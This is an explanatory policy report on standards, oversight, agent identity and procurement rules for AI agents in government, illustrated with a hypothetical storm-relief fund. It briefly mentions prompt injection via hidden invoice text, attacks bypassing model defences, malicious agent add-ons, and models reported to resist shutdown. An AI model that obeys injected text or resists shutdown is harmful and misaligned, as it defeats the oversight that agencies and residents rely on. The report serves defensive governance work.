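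Oklahoma asks for a procedure "sufficient to undo or remediate" the agent's actions but doesn't say how much repair is enough. An agency could perhaps meet this requirement with a documented and tested procedure for emailing an apology, then let the agent act alone. Some actions have no useful remedy, such as emailing 300 residents' bank details to a stranger or destroying the only copy of a record. A better rule would require agencies to estimate the harm remaining after the remedy and to get individual approval for any action where that harm is serious.

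Whether an action counts as reversible also depends partly on the agency's paperwork. If the fund can usually recover a mistaken payment in 45 days, the payment is reversible if the recovery period is set at 60 days but irreversible if it is set at 30. The state does not say how long the period should be, and it doesn't define "conditionally reversible", the class between reversible and irreversible, so two agencies could classify the same payment differently. However, all of an agency's actions count as irreversible if it has no written recovery procedures, which gives it a good incentive to write some.

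### Watching agents and stopping them

Australia relies less on advance approval. Its Digital Transformation Agency says agencies "must" maintain oversight through a human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop model. In the first, the agent waits for a person at certain points. The Digital Transformation Agency describes the second as systems running autonomously while people observe and intervene when needed. Agencies have to make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions, which is weaker than Oklahoma's requirement of a tested remedy or individual approval.

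Monitoring payments only helps if there is time to react. The storm fund makes a payment every 72 seconds on average over an eight-hour day. If the money moves instantly, someone who spots a mistaken payment is too late to stop it, though they can still stop later ones. The fund could fix this by holding each payment for an hour. Residents would hardly notice, and Ortiz could cancel a suspicious payment without approving the other 399 that day.

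Statement AGT.3 of the Australian addendum covers the design of an agent's workflow. The Digital Transformation Agency makes kill switches a "must" but lets each agency set the minimum technical requirements for them, so an agency could decide that ten seconds is fast enough, or ten minutes. Decision points, with human reviews and a route for passing problems to a person, are only a "should". This distinction is somewhat blurred because the addendum lists human review "at key stages" under a "must" elsewhere.

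Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to the same high-risk systems as Article 12. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
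- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. Its one specific approval rule covers remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14's wording suits a system that gives a score or recommendation to an official. The official can easily override a recommendation, but to "reverse the output" of an agent, someone may have to recover money it has already sent to a stranger.

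A safe state is also harder to define for an agent. If the storm fund's agent stops after instructing a payment but before updating the case, it might pay the same claim again when it restarts. The fund needs a stop procedure that checks for unfinished payments and a payments system that detects repeated instructions.

Oklahoma also requires an agent to stop itself and pass the matter to a person, instead of improvising, when it meets an undefined condition, a conflict over its boundaries or a suspected integrity failure. This could remove much of the reason for using an agent. If the property register shows an unexpected owner, the agent might usefully search for a record of the sale, but it may do so only if an unexpected owner counts as a defined condition. Software outside the model can detect an attempt to open a forbidden database, but recognising an undefined condition depends largely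 on the model, which may be just as confident when it is wrong.

The Berkeley profile is the most detailed on shutdown. PPC Land reports that it calls for automatic emergency shutdown when an agent reaches systems or data outside its authorised scope or crosses a risk threshold. The profile says organisations should decide in advance which problems need a partial shutdown and which a complete one, keep a manual method as a last resort, and investigate the cause before switching the agent back on. It also cites evidence that some advanced models resist shutdown and asks for safeguards against agents that try to get round it, so a stop button that only sends the agent a message is not enough.

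### A separate identity for each agent

An agency can stop an agent without the agent's cooperation by cutting off its access, as long as that access isn't shared with anyone. If the agent uses Ortiz's login, blocking it locks out Ortiz too. NIST says people commonly share their own logins with agents anyway. It recommends giving each agent a unique identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also makes a unique identity for each agent a "must". The trade publication Enterprise Security Tech reports that CISA and its partner agencies give similar advice.

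The permissions attached to that identity should follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Where technically feasible, Oklahoma wants agencies to block everything they have not allowed, and to issue credentials for one task at a time instead of leaving permanent access open. For the storm fund, this could work as follows:

1. Ortiz signs in and approves a payment of $180.
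2. The agent uses its own secret key to prove its identity to the fund's authorisation server.
3. The server issues a token, a short piece of signed data. It names the agent and Ortiz, and allows one payment of up to $180 to that resident within five minutes.
4. The payments system checks the token before it pays.

If the agent then tries to pay $480, the payments system blocks it. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so it holds whether the agent misread the approval or obeyed hidden text in the invoice. Several organisations that answered CAISI's request for information, including Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, wanted at least one such layer of enforcement outside the model. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises the responses, also mentions a submission citing attacks that bypassed models' own defences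 more than 90 per cent of the time.

Much of the necessary technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, can be used to issue the token, and SPIFFE gives pieces of software their own identities. Oklahoma names both as suitable. Many ordinary tokens work for anyone who steals them, but an OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a secret key that the thief would also need. The NIST post referred readers to draft guidance on managing tokens, and on 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting them.

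Delegation between agents is less settled. Permissions should shrink at each step, so if the fund's main agent asks a second agent to check invoices, the second should get permission to read invoices but not to pay them. The record should still lead back to Ortiz. The August post mentions an unfinished specification, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to carry this information along the chain. Delegation is harder still when the agents belong to different organisations. Ruan considers the Berkeley, Singapore and EU frameworks broadly adequate for agents that one organisation runs, but insufficient for agents that find each other across the internet.

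Revocation means withdrawing an agent's access. Oklahoma requires it to be "timely", while many of the organisations that responded to CAISI wanted it at machine speed. Some of them, such as Okta, sell identity software, but their demand is reasonable, because a hijacked agent with an hour-long token and no payment limit could do a great deal of harm before an administrator revoked its access by hand. Short-lived tokens help because they expire even if nobody notices the problem.

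In February, NIST was still asking in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task. The August post covered bad habits. In October, Booth and three colleagues posted the design principles promised in August. Agencies don't have to follow either post.

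Agents that belong to members of the public are a bigger problem, since the storm fund can't decide what credentials they carry. A resident might give a personal agent the password to the fund's website and ask it to file a claim. The fund would see an ordinary login and might struggle to tell whether the resident or the agent had declared that the roof was damaged. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure logins, is looking at credentials that would link an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

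## How governments use the standards when they buy agents

The storm fund can't choose the agents that residents use, but it can set conditions for the one it buys. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) describes procurement as the way AI enters government and the first line of defence for using it responsibly. Most agent standards also reach suppliers through procurement, because a standard that tells agencies what to do binds a supplier only once the supplier signs a contract containing the same requirements.

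### From tender to suspension

Suppose the fund wants to keep its agent's logs when it changes supplier. A sentence about log export in a standard has to pass through several stages before it has that effect:

1. **Tender.** The fund publishes what it wants to buy and includes log export among the requirements.
2. **Evidence.** Each bidder shows that it can do this, with a demonstration, a test report or a certificate.
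3. **Contract.** The winning bidder's promise becomes a clause, with a deadline and a penalty for failure.
4. **Acceptance test.** Before it pays in full, the fund checks that the product does what the clause requires.
5. **Audit.** The fund or an outsider checks again after launch.
6. **Suspension.** If the agent fails, the fund stops using it until the supplier fixes the problem, or ends the contract.

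A requirement can get lost at any of these stages. If the standard requires logs in a "usable" format, somebody at the fund has to define "usable" before the tender goes out. Otherwise the supplier may deliver files that only its own software can open and argue that they comply.

Audits matter more for agents than for most software, because the product keeps changing. The fund may test a model in March, and the supplier may replace it in June.

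### Oklahoma's terms for suppliers

The State of Oklahoma says most about the contract. Any contract for an agent must identify twelve things:

- the agent's autonomy level, its model provider and any components from other companies
- the tools it connects to, and its data sources and where the data is held
- what it remembers, retains and logs
- its security controls, its identity and access controls, and how people approve its actions
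- its monitoring and audit features, and how the agency can pause it, disable it or revoke its access
- the supplier's duties in incident response, audits and compliance.

The list only requires a contract to "identify" the agent's logging, so a contract that accurately described inadequate logging would satisfy it. The agency would then have bought an agent it couldn't use, because Oklahoma's logging rules apply to the agency. A careful agency will copy those rules into the contract as promises from the supplier.

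The contract has to state the agent's autonomy level, which the state's chief information officer assigns in a review. An agency that signs before the review may buy a level 4 agent under a contract that lists it as level 2.

Oklahoma is firmer about the platform that hosts the agent. As a condition of procurement, the platform must provide:

- telemetry exposed to the state, meaning live data on what the agent is doing
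- deterministic action boundaries, which are limits that give the same answer to the same request every time
- policy enforcement on calls to outside systems
- a way to pass problems to a person
- automatic suspension
- standards-based agent identity
- export of logs and configurations in usable formats.

These are capabilities without performance levels. A platform that takes an hour to suspend an agent automatically still has automatic suspension.

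An outside supplier must also provide an agent system card, which documents the agent's capabilities, limitations and known failure modes, and the testing the supplier has done. In the storm fund's card, the supplier might disclose that the agent often misreads handwritten amounts and that it has never tested the agent on hail damage. Developers already publish similar cards for models, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and settings, so a model's card would be a poor guide to how often the agent pays the wrong person.

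Oklahoma doesn't specify which tests the supplier should run, so cards from different bidders may be hard to compare. If one bidder reports 98 per cent accuracy on its own invoices and another reports 94 per cent on different ones, the fund can't tell which agent is better. To compare them, it could give every bidder the same 500 old claims, with personal details removed, and ask for the results.

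The card becomes part of the agency's review record, which becomes part of the contract. This gives the card some legal weight, since a supplier that left out a failure it knew about would have a hard time blaming the agency. But the review record also includes the agent's audit history and later reviews, which can't exist yet when the two sides sign, so the sensible solution is an annex that they update.

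Agencies have good reason to get these details right. The State of Oklahoma holds an agency responsible for everything its agent does, whatever certificates the supplier has. If the agent sends $50,000 to the wrong accounts, the fund is responsible, and the contract determines how much it can recover from the supplier.

### Two acceptance tests for the storm fund

Oklahoma leaves agencies to work out how to test the platform conditions. Automatic suspension and log export would suit a worked example, because testers can measure the results of both.

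For automatic suspension, the fund first needs a trigger and a time limit. Suppose the trigger is any request for the bank details of a resident with no open claim. If a hijacked agent could read two residents' details per second, and the fund thinks it could cope with a leak of 50, the longest acceptable delay is:

50 ÷ 2 = 25 seconds

The fund might write a maximum delay of 10 seconds into the contract to be safe, which limits the leak to about 20 residents. A five-minute delay would expose 600.

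The tester works on a copy of the system with invented residents. Waiting for the model to misbehave would take too long, so a script sends the forbidden request with the agent's credentials. The platform passes a trial if, within 10 seconds, it blocks every further request from the agent and alerts the fund. The agent must then stay suspended until a named employee restarts it. A few trials should also use an invoice with hidden instructions, to check that the controls work when the model itself makes the request.

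One successful trial is weak evidence that suspension works reliably. If suspension fails in a share *p* of attempts, the chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows how often a faulty platform would pass.

| Trials, all passed | Platform that fails 1 time in 10 | Platform that fails 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| 299 | Under 0.01% | 5% |

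At one minute per trial, 299 trials take about five hours, and nobody has to watch. But the calculation assumes the trials resemble real use. An attacker will look for conditions the tester didn't think of, so the script should vary the trigger, the time of day and how busy the system is.

For log export, the fund runs 200 invented claims. Ortiz refuses ten payments on purpose, and a script makes five attempts to open a forbidden database. The fund's own gateway counts 8,000 calls by the agent. The supplier then exports the logs and settings, with a written description of the format, and the fund hands them to an analyst who has never used the platform. With ordinary software and no help from the supplier, the analyst has one day to:

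- find records of all 8,000 calls
- list who approved each payment, and match the amounts to the payments system
- find the ten refusals and the five blocked attempts
- rebuild the agent's permissions and limits on another platform.

An export with 7,960 of the 8,000 calls would be 99.5 per cent complete, but the missing 40 could be every step of a single fraudulent claim.

Permissions are probably the hardest part to rebuild, because platforms describe them in different ways. The fund might have to settle for a readable list that the next supplier enters by hand. That is still much better than finding out on the last day of the contract that nobody knows what the agent was allowed to do.

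### What binds agencies and suppliers in Australia

Australia's addendum is written for agencies and leaves it to them to put duties on suppliers. The addendum is only guidance, but the Digital Transformation Agency writes in it that "Agencies must follow the requirements below". The text below that sentence refers agencies to related legislation, policies and standards "to consider". Any laws among them bind agencies regardless of the addendum.

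The wording on human oversight is also inconsistent. The introduction says that agents "should follow guidance to operate under human oversight", while the detailed criteria make oversight a "must". The most reasonable reading is that "must" marks what an agency has to do to claim that it follows the guidance. An Australian agency that buys an agent without a kill switch has departed from guidance it is expected to apply and may have to explain why, whereas an Oklahoma agency that buys a platform without automatic suspension has broken a binding state standard.

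In the Australian case, the supplier has breached the contract only if the contract mentions kill switches. Agencies can start from the Digital Transformation Agency's separate model clauses for AI contracts, but they would have to add the details about agents. The addendum does help with choosing a product. Under it, agencies should compare ready-made models on capability, cost, transparency and data handling. They should also secure the agent's logs, tools and data when they shut it down.

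### The US federal clause

Federal agencies follow two memoranda that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits, it sets minimum practices that include testing before deployment, monitoring and human oversight. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. Agencies are to avoid dependence on a single supplier, for example by making sure they can move their data, and to control whether suppliers may train models on government data. Both memoranda cover AI in general.

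The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many other agencies buy from, has gone further with a standard clause for AI contracts. GSA published drafts in March and June and finalized the text in late September. The clause took effect on 19 October and names agentic systems among the products it covers, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The law firm Bradley (2026) sees the clause as a sign of where federal purchasing is heading, because M-25-22 directs all agencies to adopt similar requirements.

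GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets an agency change its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), issued in January by GSA's senior procurement executive, requires GSA's staff to follow a deviation until the agency rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. Contracting officers can choose whether to add the new terms to existing contracts. If they do, the contractor gets something in return ("appropriate consideration"). Two agencies could therefore use the same agent under different terms for a while.

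The scope narrowed along the way. In the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers had to insert the clause in all contracts for AI capabilities. The final clause applies only when the government is buying AI, so a contractor that uses an agent to prepare its own invoices is normally outside it. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and Wiley describe the main terms:

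- The government can suspend its use of the model at any time, and can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government".
- The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the outputs worse.
- The contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.
- The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service.
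- If the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor's share of the costs of removing the system is capped at 25 per cent of the affected order.

The clause is mainly meant to protect government data. It covers both agents and chatbots, although an agent can do harm without leaking data. An agency that wants Oklahoma's rules on approvals or agent identity would probably have to add them itself.

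The right to suspend an agent at any time is valuable only if the agency can manage without that agent. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the first draft just after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", when federal agencies had to stop using that company's technology. Agencies with usable exports and a second supplier would have found stopping much easier.

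The June draft would have required contractors to make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions of a model side by side for 30 days after a major update and 15 days after a minor one, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. This would give the storm fund time to repeat its acceptance tests. Fifteen days is plenty if a script can run the tests overnight, but tight if clerks have to compare hundreds of decisions by hand.

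The draft also used FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses a cloud service's security once so that many agencies can rely on the result. A supplier that stayed compliant with its FedRAMP authorisation met the clause's requirement to keep government data separate from other customers' data. Reusing the assessment saves suppliers and agencies work. But FedRAMP assesses the cloud service, not the agent's actions, so an agent running on a secure service can still pay a claim that nobody approved.

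### Europe, Singapore and the IEEE

Buyers elsewhere mostly have general AI documents to adapt. The EU has voluntary model clauses for public purchases of AI, updated in 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses follow the structure of the AI Act, so they are useful on documentation and oversight. A buyer would still need to add limits on what an agent may do. Singapore's framework has no contract terms.

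IEEE 3119, published in 2025, is a process standard for public buyers of AI and automated decision systems. It covers defining the problem, evaluating the supplier and the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. The storm fund could use it to organise the whole purchase, but would still have to set its own requirement that the agent stop within 10 seconds.

### Using AI to judge bids

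News about "AI in procurement" is often about agencies that use AI to read and score bids, which raises different questions from buying AI agents. *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that industry and legal experts called in October for rules from the FAR Council, which writes the main federal purchasing regulation. No federal acquisition rule currently governs how agencies use AI in evaluating bids. The lack of a rule would matter as much to a company bidding to supply office chairs as to one bidding to supply AI.

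The two subjects overlap if an agency buys an agent and then uses it to score bids. GSA's clause would apply to the purchase, but it wouldn't settle whether a losing bidder can see how the agent reached its score. The experts' request is well timed, because the council has already begun formal rulemaking on a wider overhaul of the regulation. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* lists four proposed rules, which cover competition, planning, terminations and protests.

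The UK government's Procurement Policy Note 017 deals largely with suppliers that use AI to write their bids, and suggests questions that buyers can ask them.

### Whether voluntary standards stay voluntary

Nearly all American standards for AI agents are voluntary so far. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), an analysis for the Technology Policy Institute, argues that this matters less than it seems, because "Voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect". Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard to become binding in practice in three ways: governments will copy it into purchasing requirements, courts in negligence cases will treat it as the benchmark for reasonable care, and insurers will use it to decide whom to cover.

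The March draft of GSA's AI contract clause required contractors to provide, on request, system documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary for everyone else (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026). Oklahoma made OWASP's list of agent risks part of its threat-model rule less than eight months after the list came out in December 2025.

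Cybersecurity has a much longer record. In 2015 NIST published Special Publication 800-171, a list of about 110 security requirements for companies that hold sensitive government information on their own systems. The Defense Department told its contractors to meet them by the end of 2017. For years it mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance, and in 2019 its inspector general found that they were not consistently implementing the requirements. The department then created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which uses outside assessors for much of the more sensitive work, and began adding it to contracts in November 2025. The department's *Class Deviation* (2026) now requires contracting officers to work with the unit that needs the purchase to remove or revise a CMMC requirement.

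This supports Wallsten and Oh Lam on purchasing, with two qualifications. First, NIST wrote SP 800-171 with government contractors in mind, so its inclusion in contracts was to be expected. Second, systematic checks began ten years after the list was published, which shows that a requirement can be formally binding long before anyone finds out whether suppliers meet it.

The evidence on negligence is weaker. Ohio passed a law in 2018 that gives companies a defence against data breach lawsuits if they reasonably followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. But the law states that it does not create a minimum standard, so a company that ignores the framework isn't automatically negligent.

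Insurers have been more selective than the argument suggests. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication (for example, a code sent to a phone). The two sides agreed to void the policy. Travelers was enforcing one specific control rather than a whole framework. If agent insurance develops in the same way, insurers may start by asking whether each agent has its own login and whether somebody can switch it off.

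Purchasing is therefore the strongest of the three routes. Since some agency will probably copy a standard's text into a contract, committees should write text that makes sense as a contract term. A phrase like "organisations should consider" is harmless in voluntary guidance, but in a contract neither side can tell what would count as a breach.

### Buyers and small suppliers

Early standards make it easier for buyers to compare suppliers. If three bidders answer the same twelve questions and run the same 500 claims, the storm fund can compare them directly instead of reading three brochures with different emphases. Standard identities and log exports also make it easier to leave a supplier. This matters most at the start, because a fund that forgets to ask for exports in its first contract has little bargaining power once all its records are in the supplier's format.

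An outside CMMC assessment takes a larger share of a small company's defence sales. The Defense Department estimated that one would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger company about $118,000. That is about 3.5 per cent of defence sales for a small company that sells $1 million a year, and about 0.04 per cent for a larger one that sells $100 million a year.

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, was the only respondent to NIST's request that raised this problem directly. ACT warned that guidance designed around the largest cloud companies could shut out small developers. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and reduce burdens that fall disproportionately on some companies.

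ACT's objections to the June draft were mostly about unpredictability, though, which a standard can reduce. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) complained that the government could test a model by methods it did not have to disclose until it was already ending the contract. ACT warned that suppliers would raise their prices to cover the risk, and that small companies without big legal departments might not bid at all. Small suppliers were in effect asking for a published standard to replace the buyer's discretion. ACT wanted a description of the benchmarks when the contract is signed, a reasonable time to fix problems and an analysis of the effects on small companies. It also asked GSA to replace absolute phrases such as "no security risk" with an approach based on NIST's general Risk Management Framework.

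The final clause gave them part of this. It caps a contractor's liability for removal costs, at $50,000 on a $200,000 order. The reporting duty is also narrower than in the June draft, which covered any modification that "could affect" a system's trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. ACT had pointed out that modern software can change many times a day. But the government can still add new factors to its tests. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that some of those who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

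Demanding contract terms can also drive away the largest suppliers. The law firm Baker Botts warned that, under the March draft, AI companies that earn only a small share of their revenue from federal work might decide that selling through GSA wasn't worth it. The government would then have to buy from less capable companies.

Shared tests would ease the burden on small suppliers without weakening the requirements. If 50 agencies each write their own suspension test, a small company has to prepare for all 50. With a single test published by Oklahoma, the company could pass once and show every agency the result, much as cloud providers can reuse a FedRAMP security assessment. Each agency would then only need to test what is different about its own set-up, such as the storm fund's link to its payments system.

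## The case for setting standards now

A shared suspension test would save suppliers work whenever it was introduced, so people who want agent standards now rather than in three years need a further reason. They have offered at least five, and these support quite different kinds of standard, from a common vocabulary to an identity scheme for every agent.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of timing in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

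*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why people learn about a technology's effects late. An early technology is still changing, and its effects only show once people deploy it widely and build routines around it. The storm fund can't find out whether its clerks will stop reading invoices until they have worked beside an agent for about a year, and by then the fund may have moved half of them to other jobs.

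People often cite the dilemma as a reason to act early, but half of it is a reason not to. An argument for early standards needs three premises:

1. Agents will cause some harms that nobody can predict well today.
2. Agents get harder to change as organisations build their work around them.
3. Correcting a mistaken early standard costs less than starting late.

The third premise does most of the work. Suppose that adding a control to the fund's agent costs $10,000 now, or $100,000 once every office depends on the agent. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the early standard is wrong and the fund has to correct its system. The expected cost of acting early depends on the price of that correction:

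- If a correction costs $20,000: 10,000 + 0.5 × 20,000 = $20,000
- If a correction costs $300,000: 10,000 + 0.5 × 300,000 = $160,000

Acting early is worthwhile for an extra log field but a mistake for an identity scheme, even if the chance of error is the same. The log field is easy to correct because the fund can stop filling it in, while the identity scheme is hard to correct once every bank and supplier has built it into its software. This calculation leaves out any harm the agent does while the fund waits, which would favour acting early. It also assumes that a later standard would be right, which favours waiting.

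Collingridge's own advice was mostly about keeping down the cost of correcting a mistaken decision, which he called its "control cost". Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that people lose less if they have to abandon them. He also wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, move in small steps and continue checking a technology after it was established. Oklahoma's yearly review of its standard fits this advice well, while a standard that names one permitted design and has no review date does not.

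A sceptic can answer that nobody knows in advance which early choices will be easy to correct. Small steps may also be too slow for agents. Genus and Stirling accept that Collingridge's approach is in tension with problems that need urgent, large-scale change.

### Designing security in

The second argument is that security costs less to design in than to add later. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a filing by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, draws this lesson from the government's adoption of networked computers. FDD wants transparency, auditability and accountability to be design requirements "rather than compliance afterthoughts".

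FDD recommends a method from Idaho National Laboratory that begins with the outcomes an organisation can't permit. Engineers trace every path to each outcome and change the design to close those paths. For the storm fund, one such outcome might be an agent paying out the whole year's budget overnight. A hijacked or badly confused agent could do this. A daily limit in the payments system prevents this in either case, and it is easy to specify before the fund buys anything. Adding it later could mean renegotiating the contract, changing a live system and repeating the acceptance tests.

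Early standards may matter more for agents than for ordinary software. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a filing from the Center for a New American Security, point out that an engineer can usually find the faulty line in a program, fix it and test the fix. An agent's behaviour comes from billions of model parameters, so developers can't repair one weakness precisely, and they struggle to confirm that retraining has removed it. If repairs to the model are this unreliable, the limits around it need to be sound from the beginning.

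Anthropic (2026), the AI company that created the Model Context Protocol, told CAISI in March that most attackers still made more money from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents. It said this would change as companies gave agents more access, so the period before then was a good time to prepare. Attackers may already have been more active than this suggests, since FDD cites a February count of 824 malicious add-ons among about 10,700 in one marketplace for agents' skills.

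Official advice also favors acting early. On 30 April, the NSA (2026) announced joint guidance with Australian and other agencies. The guidance recommends building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

None of this quite proves that governments should write a standard. Developers can build in security without one, and Anthropic argues that large customers already push them to do so. A prescriptive standard could also lock in the wrong design. FDD gives no figures for how much early security saves. The argument is most convincing for controls that would suit almost any agent, such as a spending limit enforced outside the model.

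### Separate designs and slow adoption

NIST gave a commercial reason for its Agent Standards Initiative. The agency said developers may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" unless people trust agents and agents can work with each other and with outside systems.

The part about fragmentation is largely arithmetic. If 20 suppliers' agents need to reach 30 government systems, and each pair needs its own connector, programmers have to write:

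20 × 30 = 600 connectors

With one shared interface, each agent and each system needs only one:

20 + 30 = 50 connectors

If both numbers double, the totals become 2,400 and 100, so the saving grows with the market.

The argument about trust has wide support among respondents to CAISI's request for information. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found broad agreement that security concerns are a barrier to adoption. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which represents leading AI developers, called best-practice guidance essential for building trust. Hayum and colleagues think that without mature frameworks, adoption will either stall from too much caution or continue "unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction".

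Hayum and colleagues give agent identity as an example. Google's A2A protocol can secure the channel between two agents, but it doesn't verify who built either agent or which model it runs. They want an open standard for verifying this, similar to the one browsers use to check a website's certificate. The storm fund's agent could then confirm which company vouches for a roofer's agent before accepting an invoice from it. The fund would still have to decide whether to trust that company.

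Standards officials at the ITU have made a similar case. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* records this point from a 2025 workshop on AI security: "It is the right time to start security standardization for multi-agent systems". The workshop advised beginning with the governance of single agents. Participants also discussed how hard it is to keep one central register when the number of agents is growing so fast. ITU lists basic details that agent platforms could record instead, such as each agent's ID, owner, creation date and connections. An organisation that uses several platforms can combine those records only if the platforms describe agents in compatible ways.

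Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, said in ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs* that "now is the good moment to do standardization". He expected a wave of agent products within months and saw "absolutely no model" for securing them interoperably, only bespoke products from individual providers. He compared the work ahead to the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model of four decades ago, a slightly awkward precedent because the internet ended up running on a rival set of protocols.

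The Model Context Protocol is a counterexample. Anthropic released it in late 2024, and adoption spread across the industry within months, which Anthropic calls "a pace no formal standards process could match". Anthropic has an interest in promoting its own protocol, but the example suggests that a market can settle on a shared interface before any government writes one. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that an official choice would also give the winner a lasting advantage, because if NIST picks one design for agent identity, every other company will have to build around it.

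The McKinsey survey found that large organisations have also been scaling up their use of agents. They have done so without better standards, though they might have moved faster with them.

### Agents already in use

Many organisations can't wait for a settled design, because they already have agents. Perplexity, which sells agents, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, both wanted the government involved. Perplexity's filing, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports that millions of people and thousands of enterprises use the company's agents. The institute's *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) welcomed NIST's plan for guidelines and cited "rapidly accelerating" deployment.

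These users need shared terms partly so they can report the same failure in the same way. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes both sets. Nobody attacked the system, and the agent had permission to delete emails.

US federal law defines a security incident in terms of events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". The agent that deleted the emails arguably had lawful authority, so the definition fits this accident badly. Anthropic points out that all seven examples in NIST's guidance on responding to incidents begin with "an attacker". The "control incidents" that NIST, NSA and CISA defined in October probably don't cover the deleted emails either,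 because the agent didn't bypass any controls. If ten agencies had the same accident, they might record it in ten different ways, and nobody would notice the pattern.

Agencies also need to know how existing rules apply to AI agents. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for federal systems, written mainly for ordinary software. NIST is developing overlays, which are sets of additions that adapt the catalogue to new kinds of system. FDD complained in March that the overlays for AI agents were unfinished while federal agencies were already deploying them. It asked NIST to prioritize these overlays and to publish interim guidance for agencies that couldn't wait.

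Extending existing frameworks in this way was the most common position in the responses to CAISI, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam, who reviewed a docket with more than 80 substantive comments. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, supported it. CSET and others also described standards for logging and observing agents as underdeveloped. NIST can replace an overlay without rewriting the whole catalogue, an advantage Collingridge would have valued.

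Anthropic wants the government to begin with definitions and measurement. Banks and other regulated companies can't easily compare how well two agents resist prompt injection, because they have no standard method for testing it. Good tests take time to develop, so Anthropic thinks the work should start now.

This argument supports shared definitions and tests more than requirements. Even definitions can be set too early. Anthropic itself says the lack of a settled definition of "AI agent" is in some ways "a healthy sign", because developers are still trying many different designs.

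### Competition to write the rules

The last argument is that the country that writes the first usable standard will gain influence and a head start for its companies. It assumes that other countries will build on that standard.

American officials have stated this aim openly. When NIST announced its initiative, it spoke of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" and of American leadership in international standards bodies. Anthropic made a related case for industry-led groups such as the Agentic AI Foundation, which it thinks help keep the main agent standards "under American stewardship" because influence is harder to coordinate in international bodies.

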